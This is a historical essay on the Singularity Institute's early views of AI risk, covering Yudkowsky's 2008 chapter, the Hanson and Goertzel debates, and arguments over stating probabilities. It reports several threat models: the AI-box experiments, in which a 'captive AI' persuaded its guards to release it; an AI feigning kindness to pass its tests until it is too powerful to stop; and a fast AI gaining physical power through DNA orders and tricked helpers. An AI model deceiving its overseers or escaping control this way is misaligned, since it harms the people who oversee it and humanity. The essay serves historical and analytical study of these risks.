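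A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought most of the change had come about a year earlier, and remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out in late 2000 or early 2001. But Timelines dates version 0.9 to 18 April 2001, so the commenter's date is slightly early too. Gilliam's criticism must have come after the draft paper of April 2002. If Yudkowsky has at least that sequence right, his insight about optimization came later, which fits his date of late 2002.

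Yudkowsky had seriously worried about AI before. In March and July 2002, he played a captive AI in two experiments to test whether people could keep an AI safe by limiting it to a single communication channel. Both people playing his guards let him out.

The older documents support him well on some points. He recalled believing that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity but that nothing could go wrong with the Singularity itself. The forum post *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a March 1999 message in which he was "sure" that humanity would create a Singularity of some kind if it survived. He also recalled being reluctant to admit he wasn't ready to write code, because AI researchers respected people who said they needed only the money. In his email to McCullagh, he protested that the Institute was begging for the funding to start writing code and that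 people were angry with it for not having any.

In the posts, Yudkowsky understated how seriously he had taken the risk in 2001. He described his earlier interest in Friendly AI as something one should do "just to be sure", but in *Creating Friendly AI* he had written that failure could have arbitrarily large consequences and that the future of humanity was at stake.

### When did the Institute turn to safety?

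Yudkowsky's Institute aimed to speed up AI, but it was also working on safety almost from the start. McCullagh (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, reported that Yudkowsky had spent the previous eight months writing his essay on safety, so he began around August 2000, within weeks of the founding. Some later accounts instead say that he founded the Institute to speed up AI and that it turned to the risks in 2005.

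The Institute's tax forms, as Timelines quotes them, also name safety from the beginning:

| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable and self-modifying general AI, and support research on it |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, support research, and otherwise improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology |

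The form for 2000 is imperfect evidence of what the founders had in mind that July, because organizations usually complete such forms after the year ends. But Yudkowsky was already preparing his section on Friendly AI in October.

For several years the Institute pursued speed and safety together. In the April 2001 announcement "Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status", Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute was starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects, and that its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly by building the first AI to surpass humans. In a 2001 version of "Staring into the Singularity", he set a target of 2005, which he thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting with a hundred million dollars a year. He added that the Institute would like to finish around 2008.

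In July 2001 the Institute formally began work on Flare, a programming language to help build the AI, and in 2003 it cancelled the project. That April, Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the Institute needed extremely bright programmers and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. This fits his account of deciding in late 2002 that he was not ready. He still wanted to build a superhuman AI but no longer thought he knew how.

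Nothing comparable happened in 2005. Emerson (2004) was already calling the Institute a nonprofit and community for "humane AI research" in the May 2004 *SIAI Voice*. The Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and later writers may have mistaken the move for a change of purpose.

### Did his odds change?

In early 2001 Yudkowsky was still worried about nanotechnology, which he wrote had moved much faster than he expected. He also thought AI was closer, because he had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of a thousand or more. In April he forecast "a good chance" that the government would interfere and spoil the Singularity, but gave no percentage.

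By January 2004, Yudkowsky was attacking the kind of estimates he had once given. In a message to SL4, he mocked the idea that someone could raise the chance of success to 99 percent just by trying twenty times. Twenty independent attempts with about a one in five chance each would reach that figure, but attempts that share the same mistake will all fail together. He also objected to giving a probability without a theory good enough to calculate it, and to people who admitted to a "1%" chance of success instead of learning how to solve the problem.

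Yudkowsky's view changed most clearly on how dangerous an AI would be if its makers did not know how to control its goals. In 2000 he thought a superintelligence might well turn out benign on its own. By 2008 he was certain that the AI he had designed in 1997 would not have been benign. His overall estimate of the danger could not have risen much, since in 1999 he already put the chance that humanity would not survive at 70 percent or more.

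Whether the total rose depends on what happened to his other fears. These figures are illustrative and are not his:

| Beliefs | Humanity dies before AI | AI kills everyone, if built | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology is the main danger | 60% | 25% | 70% |
| AI is more dangerous, nanotechnology unchanged | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| AI is more dangerous, nanotechnology less so | 25% | 60% | 70% |

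Yudkowsky could have moved from the first row to either of the others, and his surviving statements don't show which. His stated odds also didn't always match what he felt. In March 2000 he gave the Sysop at least a 30 percent chance of failing, but he later recalled that even after he took up Friendly AI, he had not emotionally believed that failure was possible. Part of the change in 2002 may have been that he began to take seriously a risk he had already estimated.

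His advice could also have reversed even if his estimate of the total risk had stayed the same. Suppose that hurrying halves the danger before AI arrives but adds 15 percentage points to the danger from AI. Hurrying would then lower the total risk from 70 percent to 58 percent in the first row of the table, but raise it from 70 percent to 78 percent in the last row.

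## How did the Singularity Institute's circle describe the danger up to 2010?

Many people around the Singularity Institute thought that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone unless its makers had first worked out how to give it safe goals. They argued for this view without giving odds. Ben Goertzel, who rejected the view, gave the bluntest summary of it, saying that building such an AI is "highly likely" to end the human race. The Institute's own papers were worded more carefully. In 2011 Yudkowsky gave a minimum figure of 10 percent.

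The Singularity Institute's circle argued that most possible minds do not share human values. Those values are complicated, they reasoned, so builders who tried to copy them would probably get something wrong. An AI might then become far more capable than people before anyone could correct the mistake. If so, it was likely to be fatal unless somebody had solved the problem in advance.

### The chapter of 2008

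The fullest published account of the danger is *Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky (2006) had a draft ready by the end of August that year and wrote in it that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite. When he announced the draft, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*.

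He began by explaining why the odds were hard to estimate. Astronomers can use records of past asteroid strikes to estimate the yearly risk, and physicists can use well-tested theory to show that an experiment is almost certainly safe. Nobody could do either for AI, which he thought made an AI catastrophe "more worrisome, not less". But ignorance of the odds justifies neither confident reassurance nor confident alarm, so he still needed a reason to expect the worst.

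### Why a mind might not care about people

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, with every human inside a tiny circle in one corner. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He thought people overlook this because they picture every mind as human. In an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, people who said that God could attend to many things at once still retold stories as if God did one thing at a time. Another group made the same mistake, to a lesser degree, about an imaginary computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth.

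He also warned against assuming that an AI will do whatever it can do. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them. He called this mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, and one of his examples was the argument that an AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would.

His own argument, like the story about the Riemann hypothesis in *Creating Friendly AI*, doesn't require the AI to be hostile. If an AI's goal leaves people out, he wrote, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a related argument at the Institute's 2007 Singularity Summit. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) reported that Omohundro expected self-improving AIs to protect themselves and acquire resources, which could put them in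 dangerous competition with people.

The size of the map of possible AIs does not show how likely a bad outcome is, because nobody picks an AI from it at random. Yudkowsky used bridges to make the same point. Most arrangements of steel and concrete would not carry a truck, but most bridges do, because engineers start from the result they want and have a theory good enough to find a design that produces it. The danger therefore depends on whether AI builders have a comparable theory of goals, and he thought they did not.

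### Why good intentions might miss

Yudkowsky described two ways for well-meaning builders to fail. One was to choose the wrong goal, such as programming an AI to bring about communism or any other favourite political system. The early communists expected communism to make people happier, and they were wrong. An AI with a fixed instruction to introduce communism could not reconsider when it learned about the results.

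Alternatively, the builders might choose a good goal but fail to put it into the machine. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then treat it as their reward. Yudkowsky answered with a story about the US Army, which supposedly trained a program to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The program did well on photographs it had not seen, but failed in the Pentagon's tests. All the pictures with tanks had come from cloudy days, so it had learned to recognize the weather. A superintelligence trained on smiling people might similarly fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles.

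Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand source for the tank story and said it might be apocryphal. Hibbard replied that the comparison did not apply to his proposal, in which people would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness by expressing agreement. Yudkowsky mainly worried that such a system would pass every test while it was weak. As long as a machine can earn its reward only by pleasing people, it will please them. Once it has its own factories, it may find an easier way to earn the same reward, and by then people may be unable to correct it.

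Hibbard also considered AI a threat. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), he complained that experts were trying to soothe the public. He quoted a panel of the main American society of AI researchers, which in 2009 had recommended telling people about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The panel gave no number either, but its wording suggests a low risk, the opposite of what the Institute's wording suggests.

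### Why there might be no second try

Builders could correct a mistake if an AI improved slowly. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to explain why an AI might not improve slowly. A nuclear reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another, is below 1. Fermi's team added material slowly for weeks, but when *k* reached 1.0006, the radiation began to double every two minutes.

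Yudkowsky suggested thinking of an AI's improvements to itself in the same way. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, a chain that starts with one improvement will average about 1,700 in total and then stop:

1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 1.0006 more, the expected total has no limit. A tiny change in the AI could therefore make an enormous difference to the result, even if its programmers had been making steady progress for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky saw a similar jump in human history. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but only humans went on to build skyscrapers.

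The comparison with Fermi's reactor shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that one is likely. Fermi could calculate in advance which layer would bring *k* to 1, but nobody could calculate the equivalent of *k* for an AI, and it might fall as the AI used up the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky sketched how a very fast mind might then gain physical power. It could work out how proteins fold, email orders to laboratories that make DNA, and pay or trick somebody to have the delivered vials mixed. This would produce a crude molecular machine that could build better ones. He imagined this would take about a week, and stressed that it was only the fastest route he could think of.

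If the first AI to pass some threshold could stop all later ones, the outcome would depend almost entirely on that AI's goals. Somebody would have to get Friendly AI right on the first attempt, before a less careful project succeeded. He thought that if AI turned out to improve slowly, it should be possible to switch to an easier plan, in which most AIs are Friendly and keep the others in check.

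He still wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, as he had in 1999, but now only if the AI was Friendly. Nanotechnology was partly an AI risk because it would produce immensely powerful computers, which would let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it.

### What the chapter says about likelihood

The chapter has no percentage for extinction. These are its main statements about likelihood:

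| Subject | Yudkowsky's words |
|---|---|
| Sharp jumps in an AI's intelligence | "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability" |
| How quickly an AI would improve | no "narrow confidence intervals" |
| Nobody solves Friendly AI in time, although it is solvable | "still more likely" than that it is humanly impossible |
| Intelligence greater than human | "probably the single most dangerous risk we face" |
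| Humanity's long-term choices | "becoming smarter or becoming extinct" |

The first phrase implies that the chance of a sharp jump was above 50 percent, though Yudkowsky called this his current opinion and said he had no precise calculation behind it. The phrase "still more likely" only ranks two kinds of failure. It fits a 5 percent chance that Friendly AI is impossible, a 10 percent chance that it comes too late and an 85 percent chance that it succeeds, but it also fits chances of 20, 70 and 10 percent.

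"Probably the single most dangerous risk" is also a ranking, so a risk of 2 percent would qualify if every other risk were smaller. The phrase refers to greater-than-human intelligence reached by any route, including improved human brains, though Yudkowsky thought people would end up taking the AI route.

His gloomiest remark was that "the game of existential risk is already over" if future minds were no wiser than the people in history books. In that case, he thought humanity might last another century but not another million years. He hoped to create wiser minds, and he thought people could succeed in building Friendly AI.

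### Salamon, Shulman and the paper of 2010

The Institute was more restrained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short introduction for outsiders by Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman and colleagues (2010). They wrote that many kinds of AI might look safe at first but "could cause human extinction" if they went through an intelligence explosion. If such AIs found better uses for the world's energy than supporting people, human survival "would become unlikely". They gave no odds that either condition would be met, and said it was not their job to predict whether things would go well or badly.

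They also warned that an intelligent machine with the wrong goals might pass its tests on purpose, not just by accident as in the tank story. If it expected people to destroy it for having those goals, it would have a reason to imitate kindness until it was too powerful to stop.

Yudkowsky and colleagues also acknowledged that improvements might become harder to find, which would make a sudden explosion less likely. They still thought a fast rise was more plausible because the missing ingredient was software, and by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare computers to run many copies of it at high speed. They couldn't be confident that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades.

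Shulman was particularly concerned about competition. He had presented a paper on arms control in 2009, which his colleagues cited when they warned that whichever side gave up the most safety for speed might win an AI arms race. That year Salamon and Michael Anissimov also helped write a conference paper urging futurists to replace stories with probability distributions, an idea the Institute later used in its forecasting tool.

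### Disagreement inside the circle

The Institute invited people who disagreed with it to its events. At the 2007 summit, Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, asked an audience of about 600 to imagine AIs doing the work of 100,000 scientists on aging. He expected AI within ten years and probably within five. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, wanted to give machines something like a conscience and to publish their code. Bailey also reported that Hall passed on Robin Hanson's remark that people already live with superhuman psychopaths in the form of corporations and are not all dead.

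Hanson made a more developed case against the Institute in late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky argued for weeks on Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, with guest contributions by Shulman and the economist James Miller. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to make tools that help it make better tools, keep them all secret, and emerge when it is productive enough to take over most industries. An investor would want strong evidence before believing the plan would work. Hanson pointed out that Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had tried something similar. In the 1960s Engelbart led a skilled team that used computers to improve its own tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext,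 years ahead of almost everyone else. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson thought Engelbart failed because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community. He asked why a small group of AIs should do any better. He also thought information spreads more easily than it used to. Humans displaced their closest rivals almost completely, but the first farmers and factory owners soon had imitators.

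Yudkowsky agreed that information leaks would make competitors more equal, but he thought Hanson had left out the most important factor, which was how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor. A better mouse helped Engelbart's programmers work but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code improves the system making the improvements.

This is a better reply to the comparison with Engelbart than to the point about small insights. If intelligence depends on thousands of separate discoveries, a self-improving AI would still have to make them all, and might not make them faster than the rest of the world combined.

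If Hanson was right, one AI was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world, so people would have more time to notice mistakes. But slow progress wouldn't give machines good goals. This issue came up early in the debate, when Hanson used "unfriendly" to describe one competitor dominating all the others. Yudkowsky objected that the word referred to what a mind wanted and did. He argued that a mind more powerful than everyone else would still be Friendly if it left people free and unharmed, and Hanson reworded the sentence.

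### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

As the Institute's director of research, Goertzel directed only OpenCog, an open-source AI project that the Institute helped fund in 2008. The connection weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the Institute's leader. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

In October 2010 Goertzel wrote about his AI work on his blog, and supporters of the Singularity Institute filled the comments. Some hoped his project would fail so that it would not kill everybody. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust", though Goertzel doubted that this person was directly connected with the Institute.

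Goertzel (2010) replied to them all in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He defined the Scary Idea as the belief that working toward advanced AI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He said he was trying to be fair and was putting many people's views into his own words, so the phrase is good evidence of what supporters were telling him, but it is not a quotation from the Institute.

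He also varied the strength of the claim. Later in the essay he described it as the belief that an AI without proven safety is "almost sure to kill us all". But in his outline of the reasoning, such an AI would probably have a hard takeoff, which would then probably produce a mind that did not keep people around. Two steps that are each only probable don't make the result highly likely. If each has a 70 percent chance, the chance of both is 49 percent. For a 90 percent chance of extinction, each step would need a chance of about 95 percent.

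### His objections and the replies

Goertzel found it reasonably plausible that a mind picked at random would not be friendly. But he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would make a mind reluctant to crush others, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. On the forum Less Wrong, where Yudkowsky and many of the Institute's supporters wrote, one reader replied that human psychopaths manage well enough without empathy. This shows that intelligent humans can lack empathy, but not how often intelligent machines would.

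Goertzel disagreed more firmly with the claim that human values are fragile. He argued that they have changed throughout history and already take many forms, so an AI with roughly human values would not quickly become monstrous. Another reader thought he had misunderstood the problem, which was getting roughly human values into a machine in the first place. Goertzel partly agreed, since he called human values fuzzy and thought an AI should learn them by living among people. The Institute's 2010 paper likewise suggested an AI that would learn by watching people and asking them questions. The paper accepted that values should keep changing, but predicted that most random changes would make them worse.

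Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but would not estimate its odds. He considered it very unlikely before an AI had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. He expected progress toward that level to be fairly gradual, so people would see the danger coming. Yudkowsky had written in his chapter that people could not count on such warning, because those who lived through past technological revolutions usually had little.

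Goertzel had no strong opinion about how an apparently friendly AI would behave after a hard takeoff. He wanted to find out by building artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny", an artificial general intelligence that would watch over dangerous technology. The tank story is the obvious objection, since lessons from an artificial toddler may not hold for a superintelligence. A supporter added that untested code nearly always contains mistakes, and that nobody can test how an AI will behave once it no longer needs people. But without experiments, engineers may never develop the theory that the Institute wanted.

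His main complaint was that the Institute's supporters had shown only that extinction was possible, which he called "a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely". He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear logical argument for the Scary Idea. Some Less Wrong readers thought he had summarized the argument well himself. Others said that if a clear version existed, somebody should post a link to it. Some critics also wanted the Institute to publish its numbers.

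Yudkowsky gave a partial answer in his chapter. He argued that a good outcome is a very specific result, so anyone who predicts one has to explain what will bring it about, as a bridge engineer does. This is a sound reason to demand evidence of safety before anyone switches on a superhuman AI. It is less useful for estimating the odds, because builders who can't prove that a design is safe may still have a fair chance of choosing a safe one. Goertzel was right that the case for "highly likely" needed more than this argument.

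Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a computer program rests on assumptions about the physical world that scientists sometimes revise, and nobody knew how to state "safe for humans" as a precise goal. If he was right about this and his opponents were right about everything else, the only safe course was never to build the machine, but he thought people would build it regardless. He worried more that nasty people would misuse early AI, and he thought advanced AI might be humanity's best hope of surviving its other technologies. He and the Institute still agreed on some things. When Muehlhauser and Goertzel began a public discussion in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), they agreed that humanity was on a risky course in general.

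### At least 5 percent, at least 10 percent

In a 2011 online discussion in which the novelist Greg Egan argued the sceptical side, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not think the odds of badly made AI wiping people out were small, and that they were "easily larger than 10%". He gave no time limit, as one reader soon complained.

He set a lower minimum in a comment on Less Wrong, where he wrote that existential risks from AI are "not under 5%". A reader who replied identified him as the writer. He probably wrote the comment before the Institute changed its name in 2013, because he used its old initials. He was advising colleagues to directly dispute claims that the risk was small, and never to reply that even a small risk deserves attention, because that sounds like defending a weak argument.

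The two figures are compatible, since anything above 10 percent is also above 5. They may not cover the same event, because "existential risk" usually includes disasters that permanently ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. Both figures are lower bounds rather than estimates. Quoting 10 percent as Yudkowsky's opinion could badly understate it, because his statement would still be true if he believed the risk was 90 percent.

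A minimum is easier to defend than an estimate because you only have to argue that the chance isn't lower. Suppose extinction by AI takes four steps: somebody builds a superhuman AI, its goals are wrong, people fail to correct it in time, and it then kills everyone. Judith, another invented forecaster, thinks each step has at least a 60 percent chance, and perhaps as much as 90 percent, if the earlier ones happen.

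| Chance of each step | Chance of all four |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 90% | 66% |

Judith can say the risk is above 10 percent without deciding where it falls between 13 and 66 percent. To give an estimate, she would have to choose a figure in that range and explain why it should not be higher or lower. If a critic persuaded her that each step had only an even chance, she would have to give up the minimum of 10 percent but could keep the minimum of 5 percent.

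Judith's minimum of 60 percent still depends on her reasons for it. A later essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that human extinction by AI is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to estimate its odds from past cases. If that is right, past cases can't support her minimum any more than they could support an exact estimate.

In the discussion with Egan, Yudkowsky said that if somebody could show the risk was below about 1 percent, he would put AI aside until people had dealt with more realistic dangers, such as nanotechnology. That threshold was lower than his minimum estimate of 10 percent, so showing that the risk was 3 percent would have refuted his estimate without giving him a reason to stop his work.

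## Why were firm numbers so rarely published?

Yudkowsky said he avoided numbers because nobody knew how to calculate the odds, so a figure would only make a guess look like a measurement. That may explain his own writing, but it cannot fully explain why the Institute published so few figures, because some of his colleagues thought numbers were better than words. When a critic asked for the Institute's probabilities in 2010, people on Less Wrong gave several other reasons for leaving them out.

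### "Numbers should come from numbers"

Yudkowsky explained his practice in a July 2008 essay, *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He thought the laws of probability apply to all reasoning under uncertainty, but that people often can't do the calculations. He argued that someone who invents a few probabilities, combines them with the correct formula and acts on the answer may do worse than someone who relies on intuition.

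His example was catching a ball. A fielder's brain handles uncertainty in ways that work better for this task than listing the places where the ball might land and giving each one a probability. A commenter described one method, in which the fielder runs so that the ball always appears in the same direction. By doing this, the fielder meets the ball without working out where it will land.

But fielders have caught thousands of balls and learned from the ones they dropped. Nobody has practised on superhuman AI, so there is less reason to trust a feeling about it. In the same year, Yudkowsky wrote in a book chapter on cognitive biases that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. No examples of human extinction come to mind, so people may underestimate its likelihood,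 or they may overestimate it because they have seen extinction in films.

Yudkowsky also considered the standard argument for using consistent probabilities, that people without them can be led into a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose Nina pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a ball lands in the left half of a field, and another 60 cents for the same kind of ticket on the right half. She has paid $1.20 to win exactly one dollar. He accepted the argument but thought people would fall into such traps even if they made up numbers, because they can't reason well enough to avoid them. He also cared more about accuracy than consistency, and changing one estimate to match another doesn't make either accurate.

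He summed up his advice as "Numbers should come from numbers." Lottery odds meet this standard because they come from counting tickets, and he thought almost any numerical basis was better than a vague feeling. Calling a vague feeling "one in a thousand" does not meet it, because there is no reason to expect such events to happen once in a thousand times. He therefore wrote "maybe", "probably" and "surely", and thought "40%" or "95%" would look silly in their place.

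### The collider

The essay was partly a response to a talk about the Large Hadron Collider at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was about to start operating. Some people feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and physicists had published papers explaining why it could not.

The speaker guessed that there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers contained a mistake and, if they did, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. Multiplying these guesses gives a risk of at least one in a million, or more than 6,000 expected deaths in a world of more than six billion people.

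Yudkowsky objected to the numbers, which he said came "out of thin air", the phrase he had used in 2000 for his own 30 percent. He had no objection to the argument that the papers might be wrong and that nobody knew what would happen in that case. But he thought the numbers made weak reasoning seem authoritative and hid the general rule behind the argument, which would ban any physics experiment whose safety was not absolutely certain. He wanted people to debate that rule, because they would then think of more past cases and more consequences.

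Yudkowsky also thought the numbers gave the false impression that another physics paper could settle the matter, when anyone could say that the new paper might be wrong too. He suspected that the speaker would have offered the same figures whatever the physicists had published, and he put the probability at 75 percent. He was presumably joking, but one commenter found the figure useful because they would otherwise have guessed that he was more confident.

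### An inconsistency he left alone

Yudkowsky admitted that his attitude to the Large Hadron Collider was inconsistent. He would have been much more alarmed by a lottery machine known to have a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than he was by the collider. Yet he did not think he could make a million statements as well supported as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. By that test, he should have put the chance that the collider would destroy the world above one in a million, and feared it more than the lottery machine.

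A commenter argued that this position contradicts itself. Suppose Yudkowsky expects ten of his million statements to be false. A machine that picks one at random, and destroys the world if it is false, is ten times as dangerous as the lottery, so he should choose the lottery. But he has said that he prefers the collider to the lottery, and he should feel the same about every other statement he is equally sure of. The commenter can therefore offer to change the lottery a little at a time. After the first change, the world's fate depends on the collider statement instead of the lottery if the machine picks the number 500,000. After the second, it depends on another statement if the machine picks 499,999. Yudkowsky would welcome each change, but after a million of them he would have the machine he rejected.

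Yudkowsky did not know how to resolve the inconsistency. He wrote in the comments that someone can invent more than a million absurd claims that can't all be true, so they can't all have a chance above one in a million. But he also wrote that it is extremely hard for anyone to be right a million times in a row. He preferred to leave the inconsistency in place until he could see a change that would make him more accurate.

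The inconsistency concerns very small probabilities, so it has little bearing on whether he could have said "40 percent" about AI. But it does show how far he would follow his rule, since he preferred to leave a known contradiction in his beliefs than to remove it with a number he did not trust.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, all at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best case for putting numbers on what Yudkowsky said people should not quantify. Their paper, *Probing the Improbable* (2008), was finished a few months after his essay and uses the same pair of 1-in-1,000 figures, but only in an example calculation about an imaginary safety report.

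The report concludes that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. Ord and his coauthors pointed out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full calculation is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed, the total chance of disaster is just over 1 in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

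The first of the two guesses can come from numbers, as Yudkowsky required. Ord and his coauthors collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes:

| Kind of mistake | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals would retract if all were checked as closely as the best | 0.1% to 1% |
| Errors in the doses of drugs given in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample from two leading journals | about 11% |

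They also had an example from physics. An earlier safety study, for an accelerator at Brookhaven in New York, put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion for each year of operation. It reached that figure in about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the study reported. The study did contain a mistake. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and corrected the mistake.

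The second guess, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is much harder to support. Ord and colleagues conceded that people had very little idea what it should be. They asked how low it would have to be for the collider to be acceptable, rather than choosing a value. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the total risk to 6.5 billion people would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 contained a serious mistake, the chance of disaster in those cases would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought anyone who relied on such a low figure should have to argue for it.

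This avoids much of Yudkowsky's objection, because the numbers only set out what a defender of the collider would have to believe. Ord and his coauthors also answered his complaint that no new paper could make a difference. They argued that adding a second, independent safety argument makes it less likely that every argument is wrong. In their latest study, the physicists argued that black holes would decay, that any that did not decay would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that any stable, neutral ones capable of quickly consuming the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance that all three would fail would be one in a billion. A mistake in the physics they share would make that figure too low, so more arguments can reduce Yudkowsky's doubt but not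 remove it.

One of the physicists behind that study, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper that takes up the argument of Ord and his coauthors, gives this as an example of a number so small that the chance of error is far larger. So a calculated figure can still mislead people who forget that it depends on the argument behind it.

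The method changes extreme estimates of the risk from AI the most. If someone argues that the risk of extinction is one in a million, but the argument has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and the risk would then be 10 percent, the overall risk is about 0.5 percent. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If someone argues that extinction is 99.9 percent certain, but the argument has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the risk would then be 30 percent, the overall risk is about 93 percent. The method can't produce a first estimate for someone who has none.

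### "Stick your neck out"

Anissimov, the Institute's media director, took the opposite view from Yudkowsky. In July 2010 he wrote to a mailing list on existential risks, defending his choice to give a number instead of a vague word. He told futurists to "stick your neck out" and use probabilities. Other people can record a numerical estimate, check it and revise it when new evidence arrives, but they would first have to convert a phrase such as "pretty likely" into a number.

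Suppose a forecaster calls an event "pretty likely" and then finds evidence that is twice as probable if the event will happen as if it won't. If "pretty likely" meant 60 percent, the forecast should rise to 75 percent. If it meant 80 percent, the forecast should rise to 89 percent. Readers can't tell which number was meant, and the forecaster may not know either. The vague phrase also protects the forecaster, because people can later disagree about whether the forecast was wrong.

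His argument works better for some forecasts than for others. Anyone can check a predicted date for human-level AI once it has passed, but if a forecast of extinction is correct, nobody will survive to check it. Even so, people can ask a forecaster who has given a number why it hasn't changed after ten years of news.

Anissimov also asked people to stop treating numbers as absolute. He therefore shared Yudkowsky's concern that readers would mistake a guess for a fact, but Yudkowsky thought it safer not to give them a number.

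Robin Hanson had made a similar case in reply to the 2008 essay. He argued that most reasoning about society doesn't begin with numbers, so Yudkowsky's rule would have forbidden most of his estimates. Hanson was willing to pick a number out of the air as long as he revised it as soon as it seemed inconsistent with his other numbers. He thought the main danger was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to one's first figure. Another commenter replied that if anchoring is so hard to overcome, that was a reason not to pick a figure at all.

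One commenter gave a further argument for invented numbers, which was that people can't multiply feelings. Someone may have one feeling about whether the collider papers are wrong, another about whether the collider would be deadly if they are, and a third about the danger as a whole. The third feeling will probably be stronger than the first two justify. The commenter thought it was better to make up probabilities for the first two and multiply them than to make up a probability for the whole.

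A sceptic on Less Wrong listed reasons to doubt that a machine's intelligence would suddenly explode, and ranked the danger from AI well below war and economic collapse. Two days later the same person put figures on the risk: perhaps a 30 percent chance that at least one of the first couple of dozen self-improving machines would take off too fast to control, a 10 percent chance that it would lack proper safeguards, and a 10 percent chance that it would then turn on people. The product is 0.3 percent, which the sceptic called completely unacceptable. All three figures were guesses, so they did not establish the actual risk, but making the estimate showed the sceptic that an unlikely risk could still be worth worrying about.

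### The demand of November 2010

On 1 November 2010, three days after Goertzel published his objections to the "Scary Idea", a critic posted *What I would like the SIAI to publish* on Less Wrong. The critic wanted the Institute (SIAI), or anyone else who accepted the Scary Idea, to write down their probabilities and show how they had reached them. The critic complained that supporters already spoke of a high likelihood of humanity's demise, but outsiders could not check that conclusion without the figures and formulas behind it.

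The critic asked for a long list of comparisons and estimates, including:

- how the risk from AI compares with other threats to human existence, and what harm slower AI research might do;
- how likely a sudden intelligence explosion is, compared with gradual progress that people can control;
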